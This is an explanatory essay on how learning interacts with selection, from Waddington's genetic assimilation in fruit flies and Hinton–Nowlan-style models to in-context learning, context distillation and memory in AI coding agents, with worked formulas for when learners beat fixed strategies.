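The chess study *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) evolved small neural networks that rerank the moves suggested by a fixed predictor. In some runs, the networks also adjusted their connections during each game, but their offspring did not inherit those adjustments. Each run had 20 agents, and the runs comparing learning with no learning lasted 50 generations.

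The study describes three regimes. With learning, the ten runs developed increasingly different styles of play, and several were still improving at the end. Without learning, runs tended to find a good agent by luck and then stop improving, and one kept the same best agent from generation 3 onward. The third regime appeared when the predictor and the opponent were the same model. In three of four such match-ups, the networks soon stopped changing the predictor's moves, even though they could learn.

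These regimes don't measure the strength of selection. The ten runs never competed with each other, so the spread between them doesn't show whether selection within a run could distinguish good agents from bad ones. Final fitness was also about the same with learning (0.471) and without it (0.485). Learning made the runs more alike early on, which the study treats as support for a prediction by Paenke and colleagues that plasticity reduces variation, but the gain criterion concerns how fast a population's average changes rather than variation.

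A smaller test in the same study bears more directly on whether learning hides differences from selection. Two evolved agents, nicknamed the diplomat and the fighter, each played 100 games against opponents of three strengths, with learning switched off and then on.

| Opponent's rating | Learning off: diplomat, fighter | Learning on: diplomat, fighter |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 25%, 34% | 41%, 25% |
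| 1400 | 32%, 25% | 44%, 4% |
| 1600 | 25%, 17% | 37%, 5% |

Against the two stronger opponents, learning greatly widened the diplomat's lead. Against the weakest, learning put the diplomat ahead of the fighter, so a selector who looked only at innate win rates would have kept the fighter, while one who let both agents learn first would have kept the diplomat. But the study chose these two agents because they were extreme, and both had evolved with learning switched on, so the result may not hold for ordinary competitors.

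### A test for AI versions

The hiding effect can be tested in AI systems. If memory, tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's prompts and actions) bring weak and strong models to similar scores, choices between versions should depend less on innate behavior. Tools and scaffolding supplied at release are part of the inherited design, but they can hide differences between models' weights in the same way.

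Learning could also widen the differences between models. A note that three files must share a version number tends to hide a difference, because it gives a weak model an answer that a strong one might have worked out. But a model that has to learn from its own successes must first have some, and Cursor found that people won't use a bad model long enough to supply feedback. Under those conditions, the stronger model would gain more from learning.

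Average results can't show whether learning hides differences between models or guides selection. In GitHub's experiment, memories raised the share of merged changes from 83% to 90%. If two models had handled equal shares of the work, those averages could have arisen in either way. Memory might have raised the weaker model from 76% to 88% and the stronger from 90% to 92%, which would be hiding because the gap narrows. Or it might have raised the weaker from 80% to 82% and the stronger from 86% to 98%, which would be guiding because the gap widens.

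When learning hides differences between models, a company that keeps the winner of a trial would also make more mistakes. With 100 changes per model, the weaker model would win less than 1% of the time without memory and about 14% of the time with it. A longer trial would reduce the error, so this matters most when companies choose quickly.

A proper test would randomly assign a weaker and a stronger model to similar users, with and without memory. Each model would build its own notes, because the weaker one could otherwise benefit from what the stronger one had learned. The experimenters would need to record which model users kept as well as how each model scored, because selection acts through users' choices. The claim that learning hides differences from selection would be wrong if the stronger model's advantage in retaining users were as large with memory as without it.

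## How learned behavior becomes innate

When having to learn is a disadvantage, selection favors designs that have less to learn. Over many generations, a response that once needed experience or some other cue can start to appear without it. The British biologist Conrad Waddington named this process *genetic assimilation* and demonstrated it in fruit flies.

Genetic assimilation overlaps with the Baldwin effect, but neither includes all of the other. Learning can change which designs spread without the learned behavior becoming innate, and assimilation can involve responses that aren't learned, such as a change in an insect's wings after a heat shock. Inherited learning, in which a parent passes on what it learned, may also make a behavior innate. In genetic assimilation, a parent passes on only its inherited design, and the response becomes innate because designs that depend less on the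 cue that triggers it leave more descendants.

*Canalization* means that development becomes insensitive to disturbance, so that the same trait appears despite small differences in genes or surroundings. In *Genetic Assimilation and Canalisation in The Baldwin Effect*, Mills and Watson distinguish it statistically from assimilation, which moves a population's average behavior, whereas canalization narrows the spread around that average. They changed Hinton and Nowlan's model so that every individual tries random variations on its inherited design and evolution cannot reduce how much individuals vary. In the run they show, the average number of correct traits jumped from about 10 to 17 out of 20 after some 60 generations while the spread stayed the same, so assimilation occurred without canalization. Other biologists define the terms differently, and *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*,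 for example, uses assimilation to mean a loss of plasticity.

### Waddington's flies

Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, began with a wild strain of flies from Edinburgh that had normal wings at ordinary temperatures. When he heated the pupae to 40 °C for four hours, about a third grew into adults with one of the small cross-veins of the wing broken or missing. He then bred one line only from flies that responded this way and another only from flies that did not, and gave both lines the heat shock in every generation.

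| Generation | Responding flies in the line bred from responders | Responding flies in the line bred from non-responders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 23.5% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 22.6% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

Part of the jump at generation 5 came from a change in when the pupae were heated, not from selection. Waddington had found that pupae were most sensitive to heat 21 to 23 hours after they formed, and from then on he heated them only at that age, which raised the response in both lines. He could not explain why the response in the second line rose again after generation 16.

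In each generation he also raised some pupae from the first line without the shock. All of them had normal wings until generation 14, when a few lacked the vein. By generation 16, 1–2% lacked it. He bred these flies into four lines, in which 67% to 95% of flies lacked the vein at a steady 25 °C.

Selecting flies for their response to heat also changed how they developed without it. Waddington's crosses showed that many genes contributed to the trait. He suggested that their effects add up, and that the wild strain never had enough of them in one fly to cross a threshold. A rough calculation shows how this could work, assuming that each fly's genes give it a score, the scores follow a bell curve, and heat adds a fixed amount to all of them. At generation 16, 85% of heated flies crossed the threshold, so the average heated fly was 1.0 standard deviation above it. The 1–2% figure for unheated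 flies puts their average about 2.2 below it, so heat added about 3.2. In the founding strain, the average heated fly was 0.4 below the threshold. Without heat it would have been 3.6 below, and only about 1 fly in 6,000 would have lacked the vein, leaving a breeder almost nothing to select.

Waddington believed that selection had also stabilized the new form of development. If so, the stabilization was incomplete in at least one of his four lines. The trait no longer needed a shock in that line but still depended on temperature, appearing in 67% of flies at 25 °C and 99% at 18 °C.

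He also thought that the founding strain already contained all the necessary genetic variation, because otherwise too many new mutations would have had to arise in too few generations. In 2017 Laura Fanti, Lucia Piacentini and colleagues repeated the experiments with modern DNA sequencing and found that new mutations can also produce the effect, according to Genes to Genomes. Selection still had to spread those mutations. Waddington had chosen the missing vein arbitrarily, and it has no known value to a hot fly, so heat had not steered the genes toward a useful trait.

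### How long the environment must stay the same

Assimilation needs a stable environment, a cost of learning, and inherited variation that can produce the learned behavior. The first two conditions depend on each other. If a design with the innate behavior is fitter than one that has to learn it by a fraction $s$, the ratio of their shares grows by a factor of $1 + s$ per generation. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, the innate design needs

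$$n = \frac{2 \ln 99}{\ln(1 + s)}$$

generations. That is 23 generations if learning is expensive and $s$ is 0.5, but 924 if $s$ is 0.01. At 0.002, which was the advantage of closing the last open switch in Hinton and Nowlan's model, it is about 4,600. The behavior has to remain useful for all of that time.

Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, simulated populations whose environment changed either abruptly or steadily. They concluded that assimilation as biologists first proposed it is unlikely, because fixed genetic effects take much longer to replace plasticity than environments usually stay stable. The replacement happens faster when learning carries a larger penalty. In *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014), penalizing organisms for learning made assimilation effective and sped up evolution considerably.

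For AI systems, even the fast case of 23 generations would take three and a half years if a new version came out every eight weeks. The calculation also assumes that a version with the innate behavior already exists. A developer can write a useful habit into the next version's instructions in an afternoon, so developers will probably make habits innate more often than selection does.

### Downing's objection

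The third condition is easy to meet in Hinton and Nowlan's model, because every switch that an organism can learn to set has a gene that can set it from birth. Downing (2004), in *Development and the Baldwin Effect*, objects that real brains have no such correspondence. Genes guide the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns, so a learned change may have no genetic counterpart. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, while Downing put the number of human genes at 30,000 to 40,000. No gene corresponds to a chess opening, but a few genes could change the chemistry of a whole brain region and give a child a better memory for sequences. Selection might therefore make a general talent innate, even if it could never make knowledge of a chess opening innate.

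Downing added a simple kind of development to Hinton and Nowlan's model. Each genome contains a starting string of digits and a set of rules that can extend or rewrite it. Downing calls a genome that spells out the whole target string a blueprint, and one that grows the string from a short start a recipe. Either kind can leave some positions open for learning. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 50.

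| Target | 20 digits: recipes, blueprints | 40 digits: recipes, blueprints |
|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | 42, 8 | 50, 0 |
| 0011 repeated | 1, 26 | 41, 0 |
| 0 alternating with a random digit | 3, 27 | 46, 0 |
| All digits random | 1, 30 | 0, 0 |

Development helped most when the target was long and had a pattern. It could also help with long random targets, for which no short recipe exists. In 22 of 25 longer runs, a recipe first filled much of the string with open positions, which gave learning a chance to succeed, and evolution then set some of the digits directly. The strings rarely had fewer than 18 open positions. With a million guesses allowed, learning could fill that many correctly almost every time, so there was little selection pressure to set more digits directly.

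Downing did not think these results answered his objection. Working out a recipe from the pattern it produces is still extremely hard, and random mutation is a poor way to search for one.

The objection also applies to language models, because no one can tell which weights would make an agent run the tests first, and random changes to billions of weights would rarely have that effect. But developers can use gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which calculates how to adjust every weight to make a chosen behavior more likely. This removes much of the difficulty that Downing described, though the behavior then becomes innate through training rather than selection.

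### Faster learning instead of innate behavior

Selection can also favor designs that learn a behavior faster, without making any of it innate. Plasticity does not always shrink as a population adapts. *Functional genomics of acclimation and adaptation in response to thermal stress* compared heat-tolerant southern water fleas with heat-sensitive northern ones. In some genes the southern fleas responded less to temperature than the northern ones did, and in nearly as many they responded more. (The study reserves the name "Baldwin effect" for the second group, which is narrower than the usage here.)

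*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* provides the clearest demonstration in neural networks. Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez trained small networks to link items to their attributes, such as a canary to flying and singing. In each generation, they trained 100 networks for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and chose parents from the three that performed best afterwards. The offspring received slightly altered copies of their parents' *untrained* weights, so they inherited nothing their parents had learned.

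After 4,000 generations, the networks learned the task much faster than their ancestors had, but they were no better at it before training. An evolved network needed 148 epochs on average to exceed 99% accuracy, compared with 1,597 for a network with no evolutionary history.

The method of selection helps explain why the behavior stayed learned. Midler and Pan Vazquez scored the networks only after training, so a bad start didn't lower a network's score as long as it caught up in time. Evolving the better start took about 40 million epochs of training across all the networks. Each use of it saved 1,449 epochs, so it would take about 27,600 uses to save as much training as it took to evolve. That is a lot for a laboratory network but not for a commercial model with millions of users.

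The result covers one small task. The evolved networks again performed no better than untrained ones on a second task, balancing a pole, but Midler and Pan Vazquez report no test of how fast those networks could learn it. They suggest evolving bodies and controllers together as a next step, and cite 2021 work by Agrim Gupta and colleagues on simulated robots whose bodies evolved while their controllers learned.

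The ability to learn can decline when it isn't selected for. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models on one language after another and measured how efficiently they then learned Vietnamese. The extra training helped at first but eventually made them learn Vietnamese less efficiently. This decline came later in larger models. The training rewarded performance on the current language but not the speed of learning the next one.

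### In-context learning that fades

Something that looks like genetic assimilation can happen inside a single model during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers eight labeled images of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth. The eight always included examples of the same character as the ninth, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A model could therefore find the label in the prompt or memorize which label went with each character.

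To see which method a model was using, the researchers gave familiar characters new labels that appeared only in the prompt. Models first became good at this test and then lost the ability, even though their error on the training task kept falling. Earlier experiments had missed the decline because they stopped after 500,000 training steps, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

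Ku and colleagues compare this change to the one in Waddington's flies, because the model comes to depend less on the cue in its prompt. But their experiment, which varied how stable the task was and how reliable the prompt was, found the opposite order on one task. There, the model relied on its weights early on and learned to use the prompt later.

A follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), weakens the comparison further because it found that the prompt never became redundant. The fully trained networks had learned which label belonged to which character, but could give the right answer reliably only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. If it was missing, they did barely better than chance. The two strategies also shared the network's second layer, which did much the same work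 before and after the switch, while the first layer changed its role. In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained exactly the same image as the question, which made matching easier.

Here, gradient descent keeps adjusting the weights of one network, with no selection between systems. The whole shift therefore belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. *The Genomic Code* (2024) stresses that evolution is indirect by comparison, since it changes inherited designs only through differences in reproductive success.

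In-context learning can fade even when plasticity carries no penalty. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the fading as a by-product of ordinary training. In this account, the model moves toward a solution that memorizes its training tasks. A rough version of that solution happens to work on new tasks too, but the model loses this ability as the approximation improves. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, also derive the rise and fall of in-context learning from the training data and the errors of in-context and in-weight learning. They produced similar behavior in a large language model by fine-tuning it.

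Singh and colleagues describe the two strategies as competing for room in the network. They compete only in a loose sense, because the strategies don't leave copies of themselves. Selection would occur if a developer saved several checkpoints and released the one that still learned best from its prompt. This would counteract the apparent assimilation by preserving a flexible model that further training would have made more rigid.

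### Training a prompt into the weights

Developers can also make prompted behavior innate on purpose. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, one copy of a model acts as a teacher and sees a prompt $c$, while another copy, the student, does not. Training changes the student until it behaves as the teacher does. In the version presented in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes its own answers during training, and the method minimizes

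$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,T(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)\big],$$

where $q$ gives the student's probabilities for each answer to a question $x$, and $T$ gives the teacher's. The quantity KL measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match. Suppose a prompt makes the teacher run the tests first 90% of the time, and the student does so 40% of the time. For that one choice, KL is 0.75, and it falls to zero as the student's rate reaches 90%.

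A student that no longer needs the prompt can still be affected by it. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models in 14 combinations of model and task, then put the prompts back. In 8 of the 14, this lowered accuracy and often overturned answers that the student had been getting right. This can happen because the formula above constrains only what the student does *without* the prompt. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the student's behavior with and without the prompt. The share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. In Mills and Watson's terms, ordinary distillation resembles assimilation without canalization, and the penalty adds some canalization.

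In distillation, someone chooses the behavior and trains it in directly, so it is not genetic assimilation. If the prompt contains lessons that an agent learned during deployment, and later versions start from the student's weights, the process is inherited learning. For genetic assimilation, operators would have to start with many variants, none of them trained on the prompt, and keep those that needed it least.

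## When selection favors learners over fixed strategies

Selection makes a behavior innate only if the behavior stays useful for long enough. When conditions keep changing, selection may favor the ability to learn instead, but not every kind of change gives learners an advantage. If the right behavior never changed, a fixed design could have it from the start without having to learn it. If it changed at random from one task to the next, experience with one task would not help with the next. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior*, Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) compared foragers that learn how rich their habitat is with foragers that follow genetically fixed rules for leaving a patch of food. Learning was most efficient when the habitat stayed the same, but most valuable when it changed.

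### A minimal condition

Suppose a coding agent works on projects that use one of two tools for installing software. A share $p$ of the projects, at least half, use the common tool. A fixed agent always uses that tool, so it is right with probability $p$. A learner looks for evidence first, such as a note from an earlier session. The evidence is right with probability $q$, whichever tool the project uses, and finding it costs $c$. If a correct choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the learner does better when

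$$q - c > p.$$

With $q = 0.95$ and $c = 0.1$, the learner earns 0.85 on average. It beats the fixed agent if $p = 0.8$ and loses if $p = 0.9$. In the second case the evidence is still more reliable than the fixed habit, but only by 0.05, and the learner gives up 0.1 to find that evidence.

McLinn and Stephens (2006), in *What makes information valuable*, derived the version without a cost, $q > p$, and tested it on captive blue jays. A jay chose between two stimuli, one of which led to food, while a third stimulus signaled which was correct. The jays followed the signal when it was reliable and the correct choice was otherwise uncertain, and ignored it when it was unreliable and one choice was usually correct. They also ignored it when following it would have made no difference, and in some cases when it would have helped. A small hidden cost of using the signal could produce this bias against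 it.

*An experimental analysis of receiver economics* (McLinn and Stephens, 2010) let the jays choose whether to see the signal and also varied its cost. A change in reliability, uncertainty or cost alone could stop the jays using it. The formula has the same property. At $p = 0.8$, the learner in the example loses its advantage if $q$ falls to 0.85 or if $c$ rises to 0.2.

Both experiments tested how individual jays use information, not whether learners leave more offspring. The formula assumes that $p$ and $q$ stay fixed, which may not hold if the environment consists of other learning agents.

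### Predictability within and between lifetimes

When the evidence is past experience, $q$ depends on how the world changes. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens distinguished two kinds of predictability: how well conditions early in an individual's life predict later ones, and how well one generation's conditions predict the next generation's. Learning has the greatest advantage when conditions are predictable within a lifetime but not between generations. A fixed design can be enough if conditions are also predictable between generations, and experience has little value if they are unpredictable within a lifetime.

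A simple learner that repeats whatever would have been right last time illustrates the difference. Suppose the common behavior is right in 80% of tasks. If each task is independent of the one before, the learner is right with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68,$$

which is worse than always using the common behavior, even if learning is free. Now suppose that the common behavior is right for 32 tasks in a row on average, and the other one for the next 8. The common behavior is still right 80% of the time, but the answer changes only about twice in 40 tasks, so the learner is right 95% of the time. The two worlds have the same $p$ and differ only in the order of their tasks.

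This example also shows why the word "change" can cause confusion. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to when learning evolves, but find that the meaning of "change" differs markedly between models.

For AI systems, differences between users can matter as much as changes over time. When a coding agent starts work on a new repository, it doesn't know the local rules, but those rules may stay the same for years. What it learns there helps with later tasks in the same repository but is of little use in others. Learning can therefore help even if no repository ever changes its rules. By contrast, a new version of a programming language affects everyone who uses it, so the agent's developer could build knowledge of it into the agent's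 next release.

### Costs and limits

In 1998, Thomas DeWitt, Andrew Sih and David Sloan Wilson distinguished the costs of plasticity from its limits. Plasticity has a cost if an individual is less fit when it produces a trait through plasticity than when it produces the same trait innately. It has a limit if a plastic individual can't produce the best trait at all. An agent that reads a long history before every task has a cost, because the reading uses computation. An agent that can store only short notes has a limit, because it may be unable to record a complicated procedure. In the formula, a cost increases $c$, while a limit lowers $q$ by making the learner less likely to get the right result.

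Biologists have good reasons to expect plasticity to have both costs and limits. *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* cites a review of experiments that moved plants between habitats, in which about half of the traits showed no significant plasticity. If plasticity were free and unlimited, more traits should have it. But researchers often look for the costs and fail to find them. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* describes populations that evolved 1.5- to 2.9-fold increases in plasticity under fast temperature fluctuations. When researchers moved these populations to constant temperatures, where the extra plasticity was useless, they saw no marked reduction in growth. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking* similarly reports no costs in a small flowering plant.

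These results don't show that plasticity has no drawbacks. Healthier individuals might be able to sustain more plasticity, for example, which would hide its drawbacks in a comparison between individuals. In other experiments, fruit flies that researchers selected for slower aging, or for surviving on poor food as larvae, became worse at learning, which is some evidence that learning in particular has drawbacks.

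The operator of an AI agent can measure the cost of computation directly. The cost of the mistakes an agent makes before it has learned is harder to estimate, especially if a customer leaves because of them.

### Bet-hedging and shared mistakes

A lineage can also cope with uncertainty without learning. In *bet-hedging*, one inherited design produces individuals that behave differently, so some will be suited to whichever conditions arise. Some desert plants do this by producing seeds that germinate in different years. The lineage has fewer offspring on average but is less likely to suffer a disastrous generation.

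Suppose that in each generation the whole population faces condition A with probability 0.8 and condition B otherwise. An individual leaves 2 offspring if its behavior suits the condition and 0.1 if it doesn't. Gains and losses multiply over generations, so the long-run growth rate is a geometric mean. For a lineage that always prepares for A, it is

$$2^{0.8} \times 0.1^{0.2} \approx 1.10$$

per generation. If 83% of a lineage prepares for A and 17% for B, it leaves about 1.68 offspring per individual under A and 0.42 under B, and grows by

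$$1.68^{0.8} \times 0.42^{0.2} \approx 1.27.$$

Hedging lowers the average number of offspring in a single generation from 1.62 to 1.43, but the hedged lineage still takes over in the long run.

Now add learners whose evidence is right 85% of the time. If they all receive separate evidence, about 85% of them choose correctly in every generation, and the lineage grows by about 1.7. If they all rely on the same evidence, the whole generation is right or wrong together, and growth falls to

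$$2^{0.85} \times 0.1^{0.15} \approx 1.28.$$

This is barely better than hedging, and learners would fall behind if learning reduced their offspring by just 1%. The evidence is equally reliable in both cases, so $q - c > p$ does not guarantee that selection favors learners when mistakes are shared and losses compound.

Draghi, an evolutionary biologist, models how shared mistakes can prevent plasticity from evolving even when cues are informative. The problem is most serious when the first plastic mutants use only moderately reliable cues. Movement between local populations can allow plasticity to evolve anyway, probably because populations in different places don't all make the same mistake at once.

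AI systems may be particularly prone to shared mistakes. If one Copilot agent stores a wrong fact about a repository, other agents working in that repository can read it, but agents in other repositories are unaffected. A bad weight update could affect every user at once. A platform that offers many models is loosely hedging, because some may still work well when others fail. For a single AI company, the geometric mean matters only if a bad period does lasting damage, such as driving away users who don't come back.

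### Fruit flies in changing environments

Few experiments have tested these ideas by letting a population evolve. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a doctoral thesis that Stephens supervised, reports two. The first, which also appears in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009), ran for 30 generations of flies. It varied how reliable experience was, which corresponds to $q$, and how consistently the same action was best, which corresponds to $p$.

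Whether learning or non-learning evolved depended on the combination of how reliable experience was and how consistently the same action was best. This fits the formula, in which learners gain little from reliable experience if the same action is nearly always best, and don't benefit from a changing best action if experience is misleading.

The second experiment tested which cues flies would evolve to learn about. It varied the reliability of smells and colors separately, with some populations living under each combination of reliable and unreliable cues. After 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells had evolved to learn better about smells than about colors, and the reverse was true where colors were reliable. A lineage of coding agents might likewise become better at learning from test results than from users' comments if operators kept the agents that performed best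 and test results were more reliable.

Learning can also evolve where the best action never changes. In the earlier experiment with orange and pineapple jelly, populations that had a chance to learn evolved better learning, even though the experimenters always favored the same fruit. A fly with a perfect innate preference would not have needed to learn, but none of the populations started with such a preference. Under selection, a learner competes only with designs that already exist, not with the best possible fixed design used in the formula.

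### Networks that learn not to learn

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied when training produces a network that learns and when it produces one with a fixed habit. Their agents chose repeatedly between two slot machines. One always paid 0. The other's average payoff, $\mu$, was drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and stayed the same for the agent's lifetime of $T$ pulls. A larger $\sigma_p$ therefore made lifetimes differ more from one another. Individual payoffs varied around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$, so a larger $\sigma_l$ made it harder to tell which machine was better.

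Suppose an agent tries the uncertain machine $n$ times and then settles on whichever machine seems better. Its expected total payoff is

$$-n + (T - n)\,\mathrm{E}\big[\mu\,\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$, and $\mathbf{1}(\hat\mu > 0)$ equals 1 if the estimate is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term is the cost of trying, since each trial loses 1 on average. The second is the benefit over the rest of the agent's life.

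The calculation is simplest if payoffs have no noise, because one trial reveals $\mu$ exactly. The benefit per remaining pull is then the average of $\mu$, with negative values counted as zero.

| $\sigma_p$ | Chance that the uncertain machine is better | Benefit per remaining pull | Shortest lifetime in which one trial pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
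| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 4 pulls |

Noise makes learning less attractive, because an agent may need many trials and can still reach the wrong conclusion. When Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best strategy for different amounts of noise, they found a sharp boundary between conditions where the best agent explores and conditions where it never tries the uncertain machine. Where it never explores, knowing which machine was better might still be valuable, but the agent couldn't find out soon enough to benefit. Longer lifetimes moved the boundary in favor of learning, as they did in the earlier contest between a learner and a fixed agent.

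They then trained recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, on the same problem. Training adjusted the weights over many lifetimes, but within each lifetime the weights stayed fixed and only the network's internal activity could change. The trained networks explored or stuck to the safe machine under roughly the conditions the calculation predicted.

Near the boundary, the outcome depended partly on luck. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks there from different random starting weights, under conditions where learning was the better strategy in theory. Some explored and others never did. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved similarly. The two strategies perform almost equally well at the boundary, so a network that starts closer to one may never reach the other. If a company trained a single agent under such conditions and its behavior turned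 out to be fixed, that would be weak evidence that fixed behavior was better.

Lange and Sprekeler found a similar pattern in a six-by-six maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 places, and the largest in any of 11. Networks trained with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward. As lifetimes grew longer, networks searched for the medium reward and eventually for the large one. Networks did worse per step when tested with a different lifetime from the one used in training. An AI agent trained only on short tasks might similarly fail to explore when a user gives it a long one, even if exploring would lead to a better result.

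### Change that is too fast

The slot machines kept the same average payoff for a whole lifetime. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) let conditions change during life in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*. Their simulated agents predicted the value of foods from their ingredients, then received the true value plus some noise. From time to time, the ingredients' values switched between two sets. A genetic algorithm copied the best 10% of agents into each new generation and filled the rest with mutated copies of them. The agents inherited a learning rate, which determined how far they adjusted their predictions after each food.

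When switches were very rare, a low learning rate evolved. The evolved rate rose as switches became more frequent, then peaked and eventually fell to zero. Agents with a learning rate of zero kept their starting predictions, which lay halfway between the two sets of values. Noisier feedback also lowered the evolved rate, and could bring it to about zero when the two sets were fairly similar.

A simplified version shows why speed and noise both work against learning. Suppose a value is always either −1 or 1 and switches with probability $s$ at each step. A fixed agent always guesses 0, so its squared error is 1. A learner observes the value with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and moves its guess a small fraction $\eta$ of the way toward each observation. If $\eta$ is much smaller than $s$, the learner's average squared error in the long run is approximately

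$$1 - \frac{\eta}{2s}\big[1 - (3 + \sigma^2)\,s\big].$$

This is below 1 only if $s < 1/(3 + \sigma^2)$. The value lasts $1/s$ steps on average, so this average must exceed $3 + \sigma^2$ steps. The threshold is 3 steps without noise and 7 with a noise variance of 4. Larger learning steps do not lower it. If the value changes faster than this, the learner is usually adjusting to a value that is about to disappear, and it would do better to keep guessing the average.

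Giannakakis and colleagues also evolved agents that had to move around to find food. These agents' learning rates fell as switches became more frequent, without a clear initial rise. The researchers caution that they would need more data to be sure of the effect in moving agents.

### Transformers that can use the prompt or their weights

Ku and colleagues trained small transformers that could answer either from the prompt or from what training had stored in their weights, and varied how stable the task was and how reliable the prompt was. In one task, the prompt contained ten noisy points from a sine curve, and the model had to predict another point. The researchers controlled how fast the curve's height and position changed during training.

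The other task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each of 1,623 characters had one of two labels, and the model had to label the character in a question. The prompt showed two labeled characters, one of which matched the character in the question. The researchers varied how often the labels in the prompt were correct and how often a character's true label flipped during training.

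To find out which source a trained model was using, they gave it prompts that conflicted with its current training task. Let $E_{\text{prompt}}$ be the model's error when the researchers take the prompt's answer as correct, and $E_{\text{weights}}$ its error when they take the training task's answer as correct. The preference score is

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{prompt}} + E_{\text{weights}}}.$$

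A score near 1 means the model follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means it ignores the prompt and relies on its weights.

After 50,000 training steps, the results mostly agreed with the biological theory. Models relied on the prompt when it was reliable and the task kept changing, and on their weights when the task was stable. In the Omniglot task, the prompt's reliability was the main influence until the labels became very stable, with a correlation of about 0.95 between consecutive steps. At that level, a label lasts 40 steps on average. With 128 questions per step, each character came up only about three times before its label flipped, which left little opportunity to store the label in the weights.

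On Omniglot, models continued to prefer the prompt when it was always correct, even if the labels never changed. Biologists would instead expect plasticity to decline in a perfectly stable environment because maintaining it takes resources. In the formula, $p$ and $q$ can both reach 1 here, so the fixed strategy has an advantage only if $c$ is positive. Training penalized wrong answers but not the work of reading the prompt.

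Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may have almost no downside for the model, or that memorizing 1,623 labels may be too difficult. In a related test with only 100 characters, models relied on their weights at first and switched to the prompt later, whereas with all 1,623 they relied on the prompt from the start. The difficulty of memorizing therefore affects which strategy a model adopts first. But the prompts in this test were correct 95% of the time, so it doesn't establish which explanation is right when prompts are always correct.

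### From training to the market

The studies by Ku and colleagues and by Lange and Sprekeler show what gradient descent produces in a single network under a given training objective, not which of several systems a company or customer would keep. Giannakakis and colleagues did use selection, but on a score they had written themselves. Buyers also consider price, speed, and whether a system will behave tomorrow as it does today. A bank that must approve an agent's behavior before using it might choose a fixed agent over a more accurate learner. Training didn't penalize the small transformers for reading the prompt, but customers may have to pay for every token an agent reads.

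Some evidence suggests that developers value systems that adapt. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub have added memory to their products, and Cursor built a way to train its models on users' reactions. They presumably expect customers to want these features, although a company might add memory just because its competitors have it.

GitHub's randomized experiment provides better evidence of a benefit. Memory led developers to merge seven more of every hundred changes, so it was worth having if it cost less than those seven were worth. But the experiment compared the agent with the same agent without memory, and a fixed competitor could use a better model or instructions that a programmer had written for the project. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about selection, because it measured whether developers merged the agent's changes, not which agent they would have chosen.

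Memory can help an AI system keep its users even if it does little to improve the system's work. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may stay because a new one would have to learn everything from scratch. Selection then favors the learner partly because switching is inconvenient, which $q$, $c$ and $p$ don't capture. Some tools, such as one Anthropic offers, reduce this advantage by letting users move their memories to another company's assistant.

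## When the environment consists of other learners

The condition $q - c > p$ treats the reliability of experience and the success of a fixed habit as constant. When agents compete with or learn from one another, both can change as learning spreads. Suppose several coding agents share a few test machines. An agent that learns to submit its jobs at quiet times gains if the others keep fixed hours. If they all learn to do the same, those times become busy and the advantage disappears.

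### Evolutionarily stable learning rules

A learning rule is the inherited procedure by which an individual turns experience into behavior. It is *evolutionarily stable* if, once it is common, no rare alternative rule does better. Let $W(r', r)$ be the lifetime payoff, after any cost of learning, of an individual that uses rule $r'$ while nearly everyone else uses $r$. Rule $r$ is stable if

$$W(r, r) > W(r', r)$$

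for every alternative $r'$. Ignoring experience and always behaving the same way counts as one of the alternatives.

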